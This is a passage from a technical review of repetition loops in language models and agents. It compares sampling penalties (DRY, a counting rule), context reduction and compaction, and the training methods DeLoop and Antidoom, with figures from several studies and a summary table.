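*Don't Repeat Yourself* measured how often a new token extended an exact repeat of at least four tokens. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this happened at 12.4 per cent of steps without any penalty, 8.3 per cent with a repetition penalty and 6.5 per cent with DRY. A placebo that disturbed randomly chosen tokens as often as DRY intervened left the rate at 12.1 per cent, so random disturbance is not enough. The fall under DRY is unsurprising, because the measure counts exactly what DRY penalizes. In blind comparisons, however, human judges also preferred DRY's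 output for avoiding loops 48 per cent of the time and the unmodified model's 7 per cent of the time.

DRY also barely reduced a larger model's accuracy. Llama-3-70B solved 92.1 per cent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems without a penalty and 92.0 per cent with DRY. It solved 88.4 per cent with a repetition penalty and 81.2 per cent when the software banned every repeated four-token sequence.

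### Loops that survive DRY

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied what could end a loop that had already started. Top-p sampling is part of the problem because it discards improbable tokens. If its limit is 0.9 and the repeated copies have raised the probability of the loop's next token to 90 per cent, sampling can only choose that token. Chen and Wang tested 11 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences and formatted lines repeated up to 200 times. With a limit of 0.9, in 71 to 100 per cent of these passages, depending on the model, the loop's next token was the only candidate at every position in the last ten copies.

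Removing the top-p limit lets a model sample tokens that could end the loop, but this helps little on its own. At temperature 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped until it ran out of tokens in 53 of 360 formatted outputs without top-p, compared with 59 with its default settings. At temperature 1, the number fell to 24. The tokens that top-p discards therefore explain only a small part of the problem. The existing copies make another copy so probable that a model rarely leaves the loop within a few thousand tokens, even when it can.

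DRY should help here, because its penalty grows as the match gets longer. Breakers stop that growth. If the longest stretch between two breakers has $g$ tokens, the penalty can never exceed

$$\lambda b^{\,g-1-a},$$

which is 4.3 for six tokens and 13.1 for eight. Chen and Wang inserted colons into sentences at regular intervals and found that DRY left 61 per cent of loops locked when $g$ was 6 and 0.2 per cent when it was 8. When six models wrote freely with DRY switched on, 199 loops survived, and none had a stretch longer than seven tokens.

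The failed call in the calendar example, `create_event("Budget review", "3 March")`, is an example of this gap. If no more than three tokens separate one quotation mark from the next, DRY can lower a token's score inside the call by at most 0.8, however many copies the log contains.

Chen and Wang count copies instead of measuring their length. Their rule counts how many times the last 24 tokens have already occurred with the same next token, ignoring breakers. The penalty starts at 0.8 on the second occurrence and triples with each further one. They tested the rule on 1,800 formatted outputs from five models. With DRY alone, 167 outputs contained a loop, and 150 of those ran to the length limit. Adding the new rule cut the number of outputs with loops to 34, all of which ended before the limit. The rule can also penalize a format that an agent's messages legitimately share, such as the opening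 of a tool call.

#### The price in mathematics and copying

Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder problems, by 2.5 to 14.2 points. That conflicts with the Llama-3-70B result. Derivations repeat the same expressions, and DRY starts to penalize after only two matching tokens. A larger model may favor the correct token strongly enough to choose it despite the penalty, but the tests also used different settings, so model size is only one possible explanation. When Chen and Wang replaced DRY with the counting rule, accuracy returned to normal. Loops appeared in 92 of the 1,800 outputs, and one reached the limit.

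Both rules interfere when the user wants repetition. The models repeated text word for word on request more than 90 per cent of the time by default, but only about 10 per cent of the time under DRY, with or without the counting rule. On a stricter copying test, the counting rule alone caused about half as large a drop in performance as DRY.

Token penalties also don't carry over to agents. *DeLoop* tested a repetition penalty of 1.2 on an agent that used Qwen3-8B and summarized its history. The share of tasks in which the agent repeated a call and received the same result rose from 57.3 to 65.7 per cent. A tool call is short and full of formatting, and a small change in its wording can leave the action the same.

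### Leaving out the model's earlier replies

A penalty leaves the copies in the context. Huang and colleagues instead tried removing text from real conversations in two public collections. Four models, the largest of which was GPT-5.2, answered from either the full conversation or one of several reduced versions, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping the whole history. Keeping all the user's messages but replacing each reply with "[Response provided]" left the answers on topic about as often and lowered their quality slightly. Deleting the whole history seriously damaged the answers. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary worked best and made the new answers about 25 per cent shorter.

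Less history was often enough because people use one conversation for several purposes. By the team's count, 36.4 per cent of later user messages made sense without any earlier text. Others responded to a reply but contained enough detail for the model to write a new answer without the history. One user who had asked for a home storage system design responded with a numbered list of corrections, including how little data the system would have to take in each year.

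Removing a model's past replies from the context makes its answers worse when the user's message refers to something in one of those replies. One user asked for references to support a passage and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the earlier reply, the model can't identify the reference. Keeping that one reply would solve the problem, so Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when a model needs its past replies.

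The replies in these histories came from the original conversations, mostly from other models, so the main comparison tests dependence on earlier replies in general, not on a model's own words. In a further test, the histories contained each model's own replies, and leaving them out often made no difference. This is closer to a test of self-conditioning, but leaving out the replies removes copies and mistakes and shortens the context all at once, whereas Wan and colleagues' clipping experiment held the average length fixed.

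### Compaction

An agent cannot simply drop its earlier turns, because they contain the results of its work. Many harnesses use compaction, which replaces old parts of the context with a summary. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict form of compaction with seven models on 1,514 tasks that required finding and analysing data. After every step, the model rewrote a short working memory containing the goal, the work done, the values computed so far and the open questions. The model then saw this memory instead of its history.

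The prompts levelled off at about three times their initial size, while full histories grew to fourteen times. But all the models repeated actions more often, for two different reasons.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash mostly repeated steps to recover information that compaction had dropped. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 81 per cent of repeated actions instead checked a value that was still in memory. On one question about mining companies, GPT-5.5 normally needed five to seven calls. With compaction, it had recorded the answer by the ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to verify it.

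Sourati and colleagues describe this as a model distrusting its result. The memory may contribute if it records the value but not how often the agent has checked it. The context then looks much the same after each check, so the model will probably make the same decision again. Gumaan's agent also got stuck when the harness deleted its failed calls, which left few copies in its context.

Looping was worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 looped in 22 per cent of runs on tasks with one to three steps and in 70 per cent of runs on tasks with eleven or more. On the DataClaw benchmark, 42 per cent of its runs with compaction reached at least 100 model calls, compared with none without it, and compaction raised the cost eightfold. The length of a model's normal run on a task predicted looping fairly well, but the model's usual habits, such as how often it gave up, predicted looping no better than chance.

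Compaction hardly changed average accuracy. It lowered the scores of the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by 2 points on average, and raised GPT-5.4's score on DataClaw by 6.4 points. On runs whose full prompts exceeded 60,000 tokens per call, it halved the number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 5.0). Despite the smaller prompts, the average cost per task rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the type of model, because every rewrite is an additional model call.

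Most harnesses compact the context only when it fills up, so they have fewer chances to lose information. But in the *DeLoop* experiments, models also looped more with summaries of this kind. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, looped in 61.9 per cent of tasks with summaries, compared with 33.1 per cent of the same tasks with its full history.

#### What the missing record does

*DeLoop* isolated one cause by changing only whether the context included the record of the model's most recent completed call. Qwen3-8B received each of 300 histories, taken from points where it was about to act, both with and without that record. It repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it.

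A short record of a call reduces repetition almost as well as the exact record. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3 per cent of samples with the exact record, 17.6 per cent with one line stating the action and its result, and 43.3 per cent with no record. Gumaan found that an exact copy of a failed call can make a repeat more likely, which is a good reason for a harness to keep a plain statement of what happened instead.

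A record of past actions doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. When summaries listed the agent's past actions, the agent still looped in 52.0 to 62.7 per cent of runs, about as often as with ordinary summaries. In a quarter of all runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context verbatim.

### Training an agent on its own loops

If the information is available but the model doesn't use it, the remaining option is to change the model. The change can be tiny, as in Yona and colleagues' patch for attention sinks, or involve thousands of training examples, as in DITTO. DeLoop takes its training examples from the agent's own runs.

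The method builds pairs of actions to compare, using only loops that the agent eventually left. In one run, Qwen3-8B had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and got the position 3,0. Later it ran the same search twice more and got the same position each time, because it had not marked that server as visited, which it eventually did. In the resulting pair, given the history just before a repeated search, marking the server is the right choice and searching again is the wrong one. In general, the right choice is the first later action that differs from the repeated call and does not itself loop.

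Software can find these pairs without knowing the correct answer to the task. Of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3-8B, 82.6 per cent came from failed runs, so failed runs can contain a lot of useful material.

The training method is direct preference optimization. For a history $x$, a preferred action $y^+$ and a rejected action $y^-$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

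Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one. In practice, training worked almost entirely by making the looping action less likely, and the preferred action also became slightly less likely.

After training, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent. Two controls show that the choice of pairs mattered. Training on randomly chosen actions from the same runs did not make loops rarer. Training the model only to imitate the good actions, without the contrast, still left loops in 37.7 per cent of tasks.

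#### Blocking the call and blocking the choice

DeLoop tested a harness that refused to run repeated calls and instead returned the earlier result with a warning. This cut the share of tasks in which loops actually ran to 5.7 per cent. But in 71.3 per cent of tasks the agent still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8 per cent without blocking. Writing each refused call still used tokens, and the agent took almost as many steps as before.

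A blocker acts after the model has selected an output, so it does not change which outputs the model tends to select. A warning evidently does too little to change that tendency. DeLoop cut the share of tasks with a repeated proposal to 13.6 per cent and the average number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7.

A model could also avoid loops by ending tasks early. At points where the original agent had looped, the trained model ended the task 24 per cent of the time, up from 3.6 per cent. But shorter runs explain only part of the improvement, because the trained model also looped less at the same stage of a run. Between the sixth and tenth steps, 4.1 per cent of its actions were loops, compared with 22.3 per cent before training.

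#### What fewer loops did for success

For Qwen3-8B, loops seem mostly to be a sign that a run is already going badly. Before training, the model failed in 85 per cent of runs that contained a loop and 68 per cent of those that did not. If loops caused that difference, removing nearly all of them should have raised its success rate by several points, but it rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent, and the blocker left it at 25.3.

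Larger models benefited more, possibly because they were better able to use the steps they saved. The success rate rose from 45.1 to 52.3 per cent for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B.

The training also reduced useful repeated calls, such as those that check whether something has changed, from 10.6 to 5.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's steps. A version of the training with examples from more kinds of task reduced loops in four other environments, but in two of them, AppWorld and ScienceWorld, the success rate fell slightly from an already low level.

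### Antidoom

In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* described a similar approach to loops in reasoning, called Antidoom. On difficult mathematics and programming prompts, an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model fell into a loop in 10.2 per cent of its answers before Antidoom training and 1.4 per cent afterwards.

Liquid AI attributes these loops to a combination of mechanisms. One is that training makes some tokens too likely in general, so the model produces them when it is uncertain. In reasoning models, these tokens include words such as "Wait" that introduce a second thought. This resembles the risk aversion that Pipis and colleagues described, in which a model that cannot identify the next useful step returns to a familiar one. On this account, uncertainty starts the loop before any repeated text exists to reinforce it.

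Liquid AI also reports higher scores on its other tests and attributes them to the fall in looping. This is plausible, because an answer that loops until it runs out of tokens never reaches a conclusion. On the prompts where the company counted loops, the fall could raise scores by at most 8.8 percentage points, the share of answers that stopped looping.

### The remedies side by side

The trials used different definitions of a loop and different tasks, so the gains in the table do not rank the remedies.

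| Remedy | Failure addressed | Measured gain | Cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty | Repeated wording | Steps that extend an exact repeat: 12.4% to 8.3% | At strength 1.3, valid JSON fell from 97% to 23% | Open models, up to 120 billion parameters |
| DRY | Exact loops in text | Same measure: 12.4% to 6.5% | Up to 14.2 points in mathematics in one study, almost none in another; blocks requested copying | Open models, up to 120 billion parameters |
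| Counting rule added to DRY | Loops in formatted text | Loops that reach the length limit: 150 to 0 in 1,800 outputs | DRY's costs remain | Five open models, 4 to 9 billion parameters |
| Summaries of past replies | Rehashing and copied mistakes | Similar or better answers with about an eighth of the context | Loses details that a later message may refer to | Four models, including GPT-5.2 |
| Compaction after every step | Prompts that grow too long | Half the tokens where prompts exceed 60,000 | 3.3 points of accuracy on those runs; more repeated actions | Seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
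| Blocking repeated calls | Repeated tool calls | Tasks with an executed loop: 57.3% to 5.7% | Saves almost no steps and no tokens | Qwen3-8B |
| DeLoop | Repeated tool calls | Tasks with an executed loop: 57.3% to 6.1% | Requires training; fewer useful repeats | Qwen and Llama models, 8 to 32 billion parameters; figures for Qwen3-8B |
| Antidoom | Loops in reasoning | Answers that loop: 10.2% to 1.4% | Requires training | An early LFM2.5-2.6B |
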